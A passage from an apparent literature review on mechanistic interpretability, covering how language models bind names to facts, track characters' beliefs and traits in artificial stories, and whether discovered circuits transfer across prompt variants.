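| Person 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

The researchers looked for the few directions in the vectors that best predicted both numbers. When they plotted the cities along two of these directions, the cities formed a grid like the table. They moved each city's vector to many points on the grid and recorded the model's score for that city. The score was highest when the vector was in the city's own cell and fell smoothly as it moved away. Distorting the vectors along these directions reduced accuracy sharply, while doing so along random directions had little effect.

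The question was an analogy ("given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?"), so the model couldn't answer by finding a matching phrase and copying the next word. This is good causal evidence that binding by order extends to passages with several facts per person. A program generated the passages, though, and the facts in them don't change.

### Reading facts out of a short story

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether binding signals learned from templates could be read from stories. Each of their texts gives the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. The template version uses one sentence per fact, beginning "Carol lives in Italy. Samuel lives in Japan." The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo turn the facts into a one-paragraph story, then translate the story into Spanish. In one story, Carol lives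 in the Italian countryside among apple orchards, and the next sentence calls her "she" and describes her fondness for apples.

The aim was to recover all six facts from the vectors of Tulu-2-13B, an instruction-trained version of Llama 2, without asking the model any questions. A *propositional probe* does this by finding the relevant words and then grouping those that belong together.

To find the words, Feng and colleagues used four linear probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. The country probe, for instance, has one direction for each of 16 countries. It compares a token's vector with these directions and picks the closest match, or none if every match is too weak. The researchers calculated the directions from templates alone, but used held-out stories and translations to set the minimum match strength.

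The probe matches each country, occupation and food to the name with the most similar binding signal. It measures similarity only within the *binding subspace*, a small set of directions that carry binding IDs.

Finding that subspace was the hard part. The researchers could have fitted it to examples of matching and non-matching words, but it would then have covered only the IDs in those examples. They instead measured which changes the model responded to:

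1. They started with a passage such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore."
2. They moved the two names' binding IDs to the midpoint between them, and did the same for the countries. The model could no longer tell who lived where and had to guess.
3. They added a small vector x to "John" and a small vector y to "Spain", and subtracted the same vectors from "Mary" and "Singapore".
4. They asked where each person lived and averaged the probabilities of the correct answers. Call this average F(x, y).

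If x and y work as a matching pair of IDs, the model can link the names and countries again and F rises above 0.5. For small changes, this is approximately:

> F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + xᵀHy, where H = ∂²F/∂x∂y

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of F, which is why the researchers call their method Hessian-based. It records how strongly each direction in a name's vector matches each direction in a country's vector. They factorised it as H = USVᵀ, which sorts the directions by strength, and kept the strongest 50 of 5,120. The similarity between two tokens with vectors z₁ and z₂ is then:

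> d(z₁, z₂) = z₁ᵀ U S² Uᵀ z₂

Feng and colleagues confirmed by intervention that the model uses this subspace. In templates with three people, they swapped only the part of two names' vectors that lay in the 50 directions, and the model then gave each person the other's country. This worked for the third person too, although the subspace came from passages about two people. A subspace trained directly to make such swaps between two people failed when used to swap the second and third.

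### How well the probe worked

The table compares the probe with asking the model about each fact. Overlap is the number of facts found in both the probe's output and the true list, divided by the number found in either:

| Text | Probe: all six facts correct | Probe: overlap | Asking: all six facts correct | Asking: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Story by GPT-3.5-turbo | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
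| Spanish translation | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |

Many of the errors occurred in finding the words rather than in joining them. In the stories, the probes found the correct names 99% of the time, countries 92%, occupations 88% and foods 85%. If these errors were independent, the probes would have found every word in about 68% of stories. Since all six facts were correct in 55% of stories, the joining step must have worked in roughly four out of five of the stories where every word was found. The same calculation for the Spanish texts gives about three out of four. These estimates are rough because a story that causes one probe to fail may well cause another to fail.

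The binding subspace was essential. When Feng and colleagues replaced it with 50 random directions, the overlap on stories fell to 0.32, about the score expected from finding the right words but guessing which of two people each fact belonged to.

All the results on stories and Spanish texts come from decoding. The researchers swapped binding signals only in templates, so they showed that the same directions carry binding information in a story, but not that the model uses it to answer questions about the story. Another problem with decoding, raised in *World Properties without World Models* (2026), is that fixed word vectors, which ignore context, pass some of the tests researchers have used to rule out simpler explanations. That problem hardly applies here, because the pairs were random and the words "Carol" and "Italy" alone could not show that they belonged together.

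A wrong answer about a story doesn't prove that the model failed to bind the facts. When the team put "Always answer the opposite" before each story, the model gave all six correct facts in only 4% of cases when asked, but the probe still recovered them in 55%. The team also trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. It then never gave a correct set of facts when asked, but the probe's overlap was still 0.68.

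### Order still affects the signal

Feng and colleagues used new templates to test whether the probe had worked on stories by linking words that were close together or came in the same order. The probe did just as well when they put a phrase like "a dedicated advocate who cultivates rare plants" between a name and a country. It also handled "Alice lives in France. Germany is where Bob lives", in which Bob's country comes before his name.

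Order did matter when the text introduced Alice and Bob together and then said, "The latter lives in Germany. The former lives in France." The probe assigned both countries correctly 44% of the time. Guessing would give 25% and following order alone would give 0%, so the subspace contains both binding information and some information about order. In 78% of the errors, the probe gave both countries to the same person. Accuracy rose to 76% when the probe had to give one country to each person.

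The model itself had similar trouble. Given "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France", it tended to name Alice as both the first and the second person. Any story that moves back and forth between characters could cause this problem.

The results on indirect references are more encouraging. "The former" and "the latter" had binding signals similar to those of the names they stood for, whichever came first. A model reading a story needs something like this whenever "she" replaces "Marta", although "the latter" is much easier to work out than a phrase like "the wretched thing".

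The method also seems limited to two people for now. With three, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third, even though swapping their signals worked. The stories contain no changes of state, so the results apply only to binding.

### Seventeen versions of a box list

A binding signal could stay the same while the components that create and read it change. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. Their method estimates how much each connection between the model's components contributes to the answer, then keeps the top 5%. They score a circuit's *faithfulness* by how much of the model's preference for the correct answer it preserves on its own. A score of 1 means the circuit's preference matches the full model's, and 0 means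 none of the preference remains. Scores can exceed 1 when the circuit's preference is stronger than the full model's.

For entity binding, they made 17 versions of a list in which nothing moves:

- Seven versions had between two and eight pairs of objects and boxes.
- Eight versions had eight pairs and asked about a different place in the list.
- One version used full stops instead of commas.
- One version identified boxes by colour instead of letter.

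The researchers compared versions that differed in only one of these ways. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit found on one version did worse on another version than the circuit found there, by more than sampling noise could explain.

Their overall result, that 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions, covers four tasks and three models. The other tasks are addition, completing repeated sequences and identifying indirect objects. GPT-2 was too inaccurate at entity binding to include, which leaves two models for that task:

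| Model | Pairs | Both directions worked | One direction worked | Neither worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51 | 19 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 9 | 39 | 2 |
| Total | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |

The result of 28 out of 101 is almost no evidence of whether binding circuits are fragile to changes in wording, because 98 of the pairs differ in the length of the list or the place asked about. Only three involve a change of punctuation or of the way the list identifies boxes, and none involves a story. In Llama, changing letters to colours made little difference. The circuit found with letters scored 0.73 on colours, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found with colours. On letters, the circuit found with colours scored 0.68, compared with 0.65 for the circuit found with letters.

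A failure in one direction can also mean that the method found a poor circuit. In Qwen, the circuit found on the version with full stops scored 0.53 on the version with commas, where the comma circuit scored 1.10. But it also scored 0.45 on the full-stop version it was found on, where the comma circuit scored 1.07. The model may have used the same mechanism for both versions, and the method may have recovered less of it from the lists with full stops. Rai and colleagues treat only failure in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms.

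That happened in three of the binding pairs, all involving questions about the last place in a list of eight. In Qwen, the circuit for the third place scored 0.39 on the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth place's own circuit. Other failures were small. For example, Qwen's circuit for the eighth place counted as failing on the fourth even though it scored 0.92, compared with 0.98 for the fourth place's own circuit.

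The two Qwen pairs each compare a place near the middle of the list with the end, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues would expect the mixture of mechanisms to differ between those places. The Llama pair is harder to explain this way because it compares the first place with the last, and the positional mechanism should dominate at both.

The researchers also showed that a single faithful circuit can contain more than one mechanism. In Llama, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on box lists, and the circuit for box lists scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on box lists, and nearly all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. By the same reasoning, a circuit that works on a mixture of lists and stories wouldn't prove that the model handles both the same way.

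### Does a different circuit mean a different algorithm?

Studies of other tasks show larger effects of wording. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written from several templates. In one task, GPT-2 Small had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups.

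Wu and colleagues also found different circuits for different templates in Pythia-160M and in two more tasks. In one task, the model must give a number greater than another. In the other, it must supply an indirect object, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They note that *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports the same dependence on templates, using a different method on 3,000 indirect-object prompts.

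Wu and colleagues infer from this that models have redundant algorithms for the same task. They also argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can phrase it in endless ways. If that's right, a circuit found on box lists may explain little about how the model processes a story. But none of their tasks involves boxes, and both models are very small.

Rewording had a milder effect in an experiment on larger models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares circuits for prompts that ask a model to rate a text, for example on whether a sentence is grammatical. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for the original and reworded prompts always had more than 45% of their combined components in common, even when the connections between those components changed.

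But different circuits can implement the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a simple copying task in which the model sees "A B C D", some other tokens, and then "A B C" again, and must produce "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data. The 75 circuits they extracted differed enough between rare and common tokens to suggest that the models had specialised.

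Further tests gave no reliable evidence of specialisation. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the core connections shared by most token groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Patching internal vectors between rare and common tokens also worked. Even repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency found different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many sets of connections that do the same job. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) likewise reports that one task can have several working circuits with little overlap.

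To check whether these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules. One cue meant the model had to copy from the prompt, and the other meant it had to ignore the prompt and recall an association from training. The tests correctly detected different circuits and different functions. That makes the negative result on Pythia more convincing, though replacing a common token with a rare one is a much smaller change than rewording a sentence.

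The circuits in the verb-agreement task may therefore implement the same computation in different ways. Wu and colleagues give some evidence against this. When they patched a circuit meant to encourage plural verbs in one prompt into another prompt, it encouraged singular verbs instead. This result is more informative than a lack of overlap, but it is only one example.

Finding the same circuit doesn't settle the question either. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the best-known indirect-object circuit on prompts where it should fail if the published description of its algorithm is right. The circuit still worked, outperforming the full model, and most of its attention heads behaved almost exactly as before. The original work identified components that worked, but its account of the algorithm didn't correctly predict when they would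 work.

Different components also do the same job in the boxes task. Tang and colleagues found that the heads for listed objects and the heads for objects put in later are largely interchangeable. A model might use still other heads to process "slipped the ring in beside the key" in a story about Marta, and produce the same kind of binding signal. Its circuits for the list and the story would then differ, even though the signal worked the same way.

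## How do models keep track of characters, their traits and their beliefs?

To follow a story, a model has to keep each character's beliefs separate from the facts, which a list of boxes doesn't require. For example, a character may still believe that a bottle holds beer after somebody else has emptied it. Experiments on short artificial stories suggest that models track these beliefs partly with order IDs, which they also use for box lists, and partly with signals that box lists don't require.

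### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

Psychologists test children's understanding of mistaken beliefs with the story of Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Language models often pass such tests, but patching requires stories in which researchers can change one detail and leave the rest intact. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote a set of these. (Prakash also led the study that found the 72-head circuit.)

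In their main example, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to identify what one of them believes is in a container. Under the instructions, characters have beliefs only about actions they performed or saw, and the model should answer "unknown" for anything else. So Bob believes the bottle contains beer, and he has no belief about the cup.

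Of the 15 models the researchers tested, only Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored above 80% both on these stories and on a version that adds who can see whom. Gemma-3-27B scored 53% on the first version and 39% on the second. The researchers mainly examined Llama-3-70B, using 80 stories per experiment that it had answered correctly. Their account therefore describes how a model succeeds at the task and doesn't cover what happens in the many models that fail.

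They found that the model uses *lookbacks*, in which it copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the *address*, goes to an earlier token, next to content that may be useful later, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later token. Because the pointer matches the address, attention at the later token selects the earlier one and fetches the payload. This suits a model that processes a story before the question, since it can label the content and leave it in place instead of preparing an answer to every possible question.

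For "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", the steps are:

1. The model gives Bob, the bottle and the beer order IDs that mark each as the first of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee get IDs that mark them as second.
2. It copies Bob's ID and the bottle's ID to the word "beer". Together they form an address, and the payload is the beer's own order ID.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their IDs to the last token. This pointer matches the address at "beer", so the model retrieves "first drink". This is the *binding lookback*.
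4. "First drink" then becomes a pointer itself. It matches the order ID at "beer", and the model retrieves the word. This is the *answer lookback*.

Patching can separate the last two steps, even though both lead to the word "beer". Suppose the question is about Carla's cup, which holds coffee. In the counterfactual story, Carla and her cup come first and the cup holds tea. If the counterfactual run's vector at the last token contains the word itself, patching it into the original run should produce "tea". If it contains only "first drink", the model should answer "beer", the first drink in the original story, which is the wrong answer for both stories. The model answered "beer" after patches at layers 34 to 52 and "tea" after patches beyond layer 56. It therefore has only a pointer at first and retrieves the word somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

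The researchers located the address in a second experiment. They reversed the order of the two sentences, which changed the order IDs but not the words. They then replaced the vectors for "beer" and "coffee" with the vectors for the same words from the reversed story. At layers 33 to 38, this switched the answer to the other drink.

The best evidence that the pointer and the address are both copies of the order IDs comes from two patching experiments. In the first, the researchers gave the names and containers the order IDs from a reversed story. If the pointer and the address are both copies of those IDs, they should change together and still match, so the answer should stay the same, and it mostly did. In the second, the researchers repeated the patch but held the vectors for the drinks fixed, so the address could no longer change with the pointer. The answer then switched to the other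 drink, an effect that appeared at layers 20 to 34.

So far, this is the same kind of binding as in a box list, where the 72-head circuit also passed a position to heads that fetched the object. But here the address combines a character with a container, so the model can answer "beer" for Bob and the bottle but "unknown" for Bob and the cup. The stories hardly test belief tracking, because no character sees another and each character's beliefs are just a record of what that character did. They also don't test state tracking, because nothing changes after a container has been filled.

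The stories also have only two characters. *Mixing Mechanisms* reports that position becomes an unreliable guide to the middle entities as the number of entities grows, and stories with two characters can't test this. However, Prakash and colleagues found the same two lookbacks in Qwen2.5-14B with three characters, three containers and three drinks.

### When Bob can see Carla

Belief matters more in the version that ends, "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee, while Carla still has no belief about the bottle.

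Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this. The model creates a *visibility ID* at the sentence about who can see whom. It keeps one copy there as an address and passes another to later tokens as a pointer. At the question, the model uses the pointer to retrieve information about the character Bob can see, and answers with that information.

To test this, the researchers used pairs of stories that differed in whether the character in the question could see the other one. They patched vectors from the story with visibility into the story without it, and checked whether "unknown" changed to the name of a drink:

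| Vectors replaced | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch works alone, but the two together do. A lookback explains this well. By those layers, the model has already made both copies of the visibility ID, so replacing only one leaves a pointer that doesn't match its address.

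The researchers are less certain about what the pointer retrieves. Blocking attention from the visibility sentence to earlier parts of the story disrupted the effect, and they suspect that the pointer retrieves Carla's order ID. But with only two characters, they can't tell whether the retrieved information identifies Carla specifically or just "the other person". A third character would help, but none of the three models consistently solved three-character stories with visibility sentences.

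The model might work out Bob's belief only when it reaches the question, as Tang and colleagues found models do in tasks about boxes. These stories are a poor test of this because the visibility sentences come directly before the question, which leaves almost no text in between where the model could store an updated belief.

### Belief stories from another dataset

Prakash and colleagues also tested Llama-3-70B on BigToM, a set of more varied belief stories that other researchers generated from causal templates. One of its questions turns on whether a character expects almond milk or oat milk. The layers matched closely:

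| Where the patch changed the answer | Restaurant stories | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, as a pointer to the answer | 34 to 52 | 33 to 51 |
| Last token, as the answer itself | After 56 | After 59 |
| Sentence about what a character sees | 10 to 23 | Up to 17 |
| Question tokens, for visibility | After 31 | After 26 |

However, the directions that carried the information differed substantially between the two datasets. For example, the pointer at the last token encoded the place of the correct answer in both datasets, but in different parts of the vector. The model seems to follow the same steps in the same order for both, but with different signals.

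The patches changed the answers in both datasets, but by the strictest standard for "the same means", a pointer from a restaurant story would also have to work in a BigToM story. The researchers don't report testing this, and the different directions give some reason to doubt it would work. In this respect, the result is less encouraging than Feng and Steinhardt's transfer of binding IDs between synthetic tasks.

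Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM results preliminary. They couldn't repeat every experiment, because changing one detail often makes the rest of a story incoherent. In one story, somebody opens a gate and water floods out. If the gate stays closed in the counterfactual, the flood that follows makes no sense.

### Outdated beliefs and outdated photographs

In the restaurant, a character either has the right belief or none. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied beliefs that go out of date, and tested whether models handle them differently from other outdated records. Their main model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and their three tasks were:

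- *Belief.* Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
- *Photograph.* Somebody photographs the truck before Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show the truck?
- *Code.* A Python program copies a list and then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

Each task also had a version in which the record is up to date. In these versions, Alice watches Bob move the truck, the photographer arrives after the move, or the program gives the list a second name instead of copying it.

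The researchers patched attention heads one at a time and found two largely separate groups. Heads around layers 29 to 35 detected whether the record differed from the current facts, and heads in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the answer. When both the record's status and the correct answer changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects when each changed alone, with a correlation of 0.98.

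The first group of heads did much the same job in all three tasks. Effects across heads in the belief task had a correlation of 0.76 with those in the photograph task and 0.90 with those in the code task. The researchers then calculated the average difference between outdated and up-to-date records in one task and added it to 22 of these heads in another. On belief questions, this moved the model's scores towards the alternative answer by 23.2 points when the difference came from photographs and 15.6 when it came from code, compared with 20.9 when it came from the belief stories themselves. When the researchers shuffled the same changes among the heads, the scores barely changed.

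Transfer in other directions was weaker. On photograph questions, the difference taken from belief stories had 68% of the effect of the difference taken from photographs, and the one taken from code had 23%. On code questions, the other two differences had 36% and 39% of the effect of code's own. The three tasks therefore share a signal, but probably not everything the model uses to solve them.

This goes beyond findings from box lists, where only the current contents matter and old locations only cause errors. Sahin and colleagues suggest that their signal determines whether a lookback fetches the old value or the current one. This fits Oh and Demberg's finding that models leave the original pairs in place when items are swapped. If the old pair remains, a model can use it to answer a question about someone who missed the change.

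The stories followed three templates, each with only two possible answers. Sahin and colleagues warn against extending the results to more natural stories, and cite a test that varies who enters, leaves, talks and moves things. On stories chosen to be difficult, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% and Llama-3.1-70B's to 0%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes probing studies that found similar fragility inside models. When researchers changed a prompt, the models' representation of the facts stayed fairly stable, but their representation of other people's beliefs shifted even with changes that should not have mattered.

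### Is a belief like a painting?

A belief is one of many contexts in which something can differ from reality. A cup that is red now may have been blue yesterday, or may be blue in a painting or a dream. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called such contexts *mental spaces* and argued that language builds them all by the same operation. Formal semantics usually treats them separately, because different inferences are valid in each.

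Two related papers from July 2026 look for that operation in language models. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, began with belief alone. They tested Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models with 7 or 14 billion parameters on texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They trained a search procedure to find a few directions in a model's vectors that would change the answer when patched.

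They found two sets of directions. The first, at the colour word, acts as a slot that holds the colour. Directions found using questions about Anna's belief were 87% to 95% as effective on questions about reality, so the slot doesn't depend on whose version of the facts the question concerns. The second set, at the end of the question, selects Anna's version or the real one, and the researchers call it a *router*. They took the router from a text about a different object in a different colour and patched it into the text about the cup. The answer changed to the cup's other colour and never to the colour from the donor text, so the router had carried only the choice of version.

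The same study compared beliefs that a text states with beliefs that a model has to infer. In one text, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. Changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. Directions found using stated beliefs also worked on inferred ones, so the model seems to store both kinds in the same slot. Steele and colleagues propose that a visibility lookback fills the slot when the model has to infer the belief.

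*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), by the same three researchers, extends the work to nine kinds of context: paintings, beliefs, dreams, films, the past, yesterday, hypotheticals, possibilities and reported speech. Each text gives an object two of four possible colours, then mentions the object again. For example, a cup might be blue in reality and green in a painting. The main models were Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B, all of which are small. In Qwen, probes at the final "cup" identified the real colour 96% of the time and the painted colour 94% of the time.

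The main experiment tested whether directions that controlled the colour in one context, such as a hypothetical, also controlled it in another, such as a belief. A score of 0 means the directions worked no better than random ones, and 1 means they worked as well as in their original context. The average score was 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon3, all above the 0.7 threshold the researchers had set in advance. This experiment covered five of the nine contexts. Directions from texts about the past also worked on texts about the future, but directions from paintings transferred less well than the others.

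A simpler explanation could also account for the transfer scores. The procedure looked for directions that would make the model give the donor text's colour. Directions that carried only the colour, with no information about context, might do this for beliefs and hypotheticals alike. Patching from a donor with a different colour, as in the belief study, can separate the two explanations. When Steele and colleagues did this for paintings, the model mostly gave the original text's own painted colour. That supports a router for paintings, but it doesn't show that one router transfers between contexts. The claim of a single mechanism is therefore less well supported than the distinction between slot and router.

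Testing tracking with questions may not reveal the information a model uses to reason. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue or green objects go to Anna and red or brown ones go to Ben. One set of directions changed the colour that the model reported in every case but never changed the recipient. Another set changed the recipient in every case and the reported colour in 32%. The separation was less clean in Falcon3, where the directions for the reported colour also changed the recipient 49% of the time. In a story, a patch that changes a model's answer about where a key is might not change its prediction of what a character will do with the key.

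Like the work on boxes, this study suggests that models retrieve information when they need it. In texts with two objects, the other object's colours were almost as easy to read at the word "cup" as the cup's own, and the difference disappeared after about 16 filler sentences. The model evidently doesn't keep a clean record of an object's properties at each mention of it.

The texts are as artificial as box lists, although some of the results held across four phrasings of each context. The authors say that fully naturalistic text remains untested. The study extends box-list binding by requiring the model to select a context as well as an object. Marta's story has only one context, but most fiction has many because characters remember, plan, lie and dream.

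### Eight characters, four sentences each

Stories also tend to imply characters' traits instead of stating them. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) wrote prompts that introduce eight characters, each described by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four sentences that imply one of 15 traits, such as patience or ambition. One character, George, watches raindrops trace paths down windows and keeps smooth stones in his pockets. These descriptions are far closer to fiction than "Alice is tall", though they contain no events.

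The researchers recorded the vector at the full stop of each of the four sentences, at layer 45 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers. They wanted to find out whether a token in one character's description also contains the traits of earlier characters. An ordinary probe assumes that a trait looks the same wherever it appears. Theirs allowed for several forms, which they call *slots*. For each character and token, it calculates:

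> prediction = softmax(α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + α₃z₃ + α₄z₄)

Each z is a list of scores for the 15 traits, produced by one of four linear classifiers. The weights α determine how much each classifier counts, and the probe calculates them from the same vector, separately for each character. Softmax turns the total scores into probabilities. The training did not specify what the slots should represent.

Two of the slots had a clear function. A *current-entity slot* held the trait of the character the text was describing, and a *prior-entity slot* held the trait of the character before that. In a list where Bob follows Alice, the tokens about Bob would hold Bob's trait in the first slot and Alice's in the second. The two slots read from different directions, and the correlation between their weights was only 0.11. Traits of characters further back were hard to read, except the first character's.

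Overall accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four. These figures are low because the probe had to predict the trait of every character so far, at every token. A probe that was perfect on the current character and guessed the rest would score about 27%, and one that was perfect on the current and previous characters would score about 46%. The first two slots therefore roughly track the current and previous characters, as their names suggest. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.3-70B showed a similar gain from a second slot.

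Bogdan and Lindsey split the training and test data by prompt but drew the descriptions for both from the same pool. The same description could appear in both sets, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise particular descriptions instead of the traits they imply.

### Who came after Alice, and who is tall?

To test whether the model uses these slots, Bogdan and Lindsey gave it lists of six characters, each with one stated trait. In their example, Alice is tall, Bob comes next and is cool, and Carol and David follow him.

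For the question "Who came after Alice?", the counterfactual list swaps Alice and Carol, which makes David the person after Alice. The researchers patched only the sentences about Bob and David, leaving those about Alice and Carol unchanged. The model's preference moved from "Bob" towards "David". Bob's tokens must therefore have carried something like "the previous person was Alice", which the model used to find him. As this explanation would predict, the patch worked better on the part of attention that determines which token to select than on the part that determines what to copy.

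The researchers also asked the model whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. At the word "cool" in Bob's sentence, they added the direction for "the previous character is uncool" and subtracted the direction for "the previous character is tall". This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the reverse change made it less likely. The effect arose in the layers' feed-forward components, which process each token separately, so the model seems to compare the two slots within a single token. These conflicts are between two characters' traits, not between one character's trait and later behaviour.

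The prior-entity slot made no difference to simpler questions:

| Question | Does patching or steering the previous character's information on the next character's tokens change the answer? |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Yes |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | Yes |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | No |
| What is the tall character's name? | No |

For the last two, the model relied on Alice's tokens. Patching them changed the answer, while patching Bob's had almost no effect, even though a probe could find Alice's trait in Bob's tokens. Similarly, a probe could read precise information at the box number in Tang and colleagues' removal sentences, but the model didn't seem to use it.

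All of these causal tests used the short lists, in which every trait is a single stated word. The only evidence for the longer descriptions comes from decoding. Bogdan and Lindsey calculated the steering directions from averages over 1,000 separate lists, not from the probe. They haven't shown that the slots in George's description have the same directions as those in the list, or that the model uses them when it answers a question about George.

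The current-entity slot fits what researchers already knew about binding, since it keeps a trait on the tokens of the character who has it. The prior-entity slot is new, because studies of box lists had found signals for an entity's own place in the order, but not a second copy of its neighbour's properties in a different form. Such a copy might help a model follow a story when two characters argue or one reacts to the other. But each character in these prompts appears only once, whereas characters in a story take turns.

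### Two people and one word

The limits of the prior-entity slot led Bogdan and Lindsey to a test of grammar:

> Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.

If Alice prepares food, Bob prepares drinks, and Bob consumes the food, people can easily say what Bob prepares. This is awkward for a model that binds by attaching information to tokens, because "food" belongs both to Alice's preparing and to Bob's consuming. Feng and Steinhardt's sentences with "respectively" avoid this problem because each person has a separate country to carry the binding.

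The researchers wrote 100 pairs of sentences like these and asked four questions about each. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance (50%). Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made frequent mistakes. A model can reach 75% by storing one of the two bindings on each object and guessing the other, so a score of up to 75% doesn't show that it has both.

Two controls suggest that the shared word causes the difficulty. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where "food" appears only once but before both names. The model can then store one binding at "Alice" and the other at "Bob".

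Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest closed models in the test, succeeded most consistently. They might store two bindings on one token, or one on "food" and the other on the full stop after it. Bogdan and Lindsey saw only these models' answers, so they can't tell which. The models had to answer immediately. With room to reason, a model could rewrite the sentence as two simpler ones, giving each binding its own token.

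## What has been found with stories that were not built from templates?

Studies of stories not built from templates have mostly tested whether a model detects contradictions or avoids writing them. These tests measure tracking only indirectly, because a model can represent where everything is and still miss a plot hole. A few studies have also examined models' internal representations as they process freer texts, but none has shown that a binding signal found in lists plays the same role in a story written by a person.

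### A vegetarian orders a cheeseburger

Psychologists who study reading use pairs of stories that differ in one detail. In one version, Mary is a vegetarian and later orders a cheeseburger. In the other, she orders the same meal, but nothing earlier conflicts with it. Readers detect the conflict immediately, even when the sentence about her order fits the ones just before it.

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), by de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, tests six open models on 25 such pairs, 18 written by psychologists and seven by the researchers with Claude. Both versions of a pair contain the same target sentence, such as the one about the order, and whether it makes sense depends only on the situation described before it. The researchers measured the models' behaviour and decoded information from their vectors, but did not intervene.

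The models did react to the conflicts. The researchers measured *perplexity*, which is higher the less likely a model finds a piece of text. On average, all six models found the target sentence less likely in the incoherent version, and perplexity separated the two versions with 69% to 88% accuracy. A linear probe at the end of the target sentence did about as well or better. But when the researchers asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, most gave both versions similar scores:

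| Model | Probe after the target sentence | Probe at the end of the story | Average rating, coherent version | Average rating, incoherent version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85.0% | 60.0% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
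| Qwen3 8B | 84.2% | 62.5% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

Asking the models a true-or-false question about whether the story was coherent didn't help. The last two models in the table reason in writing before they answer, which didn't reliably help either. Qwen3 8B sometimes reported problems that weren't there. In one story, it described a man's extra workouts before and after his walks as odd.

The probe had two advantages over a model rating a story. The researchers trained it on labelled stories and gave it the sentence to examine, while the model had to find the problem itself. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the models knew about the contradiction and failed to report it. De Langis and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may detect that something is unexpected, which isn't the same as incoherent, since good stories contain many unexpected events.

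In the version published in 2026, De Langis and colleagues write that the separation disappears by the end of the narrative and weakens when the differences are subtler. "Disappears" is too strong for the two largest models in the table, for which the probe was still right 82% of the time. Even when the signal at the last token is weak, the model could still retrieve the information from earlier tokens, as models do with box lists.

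### Mary's diet and Tim's jeans

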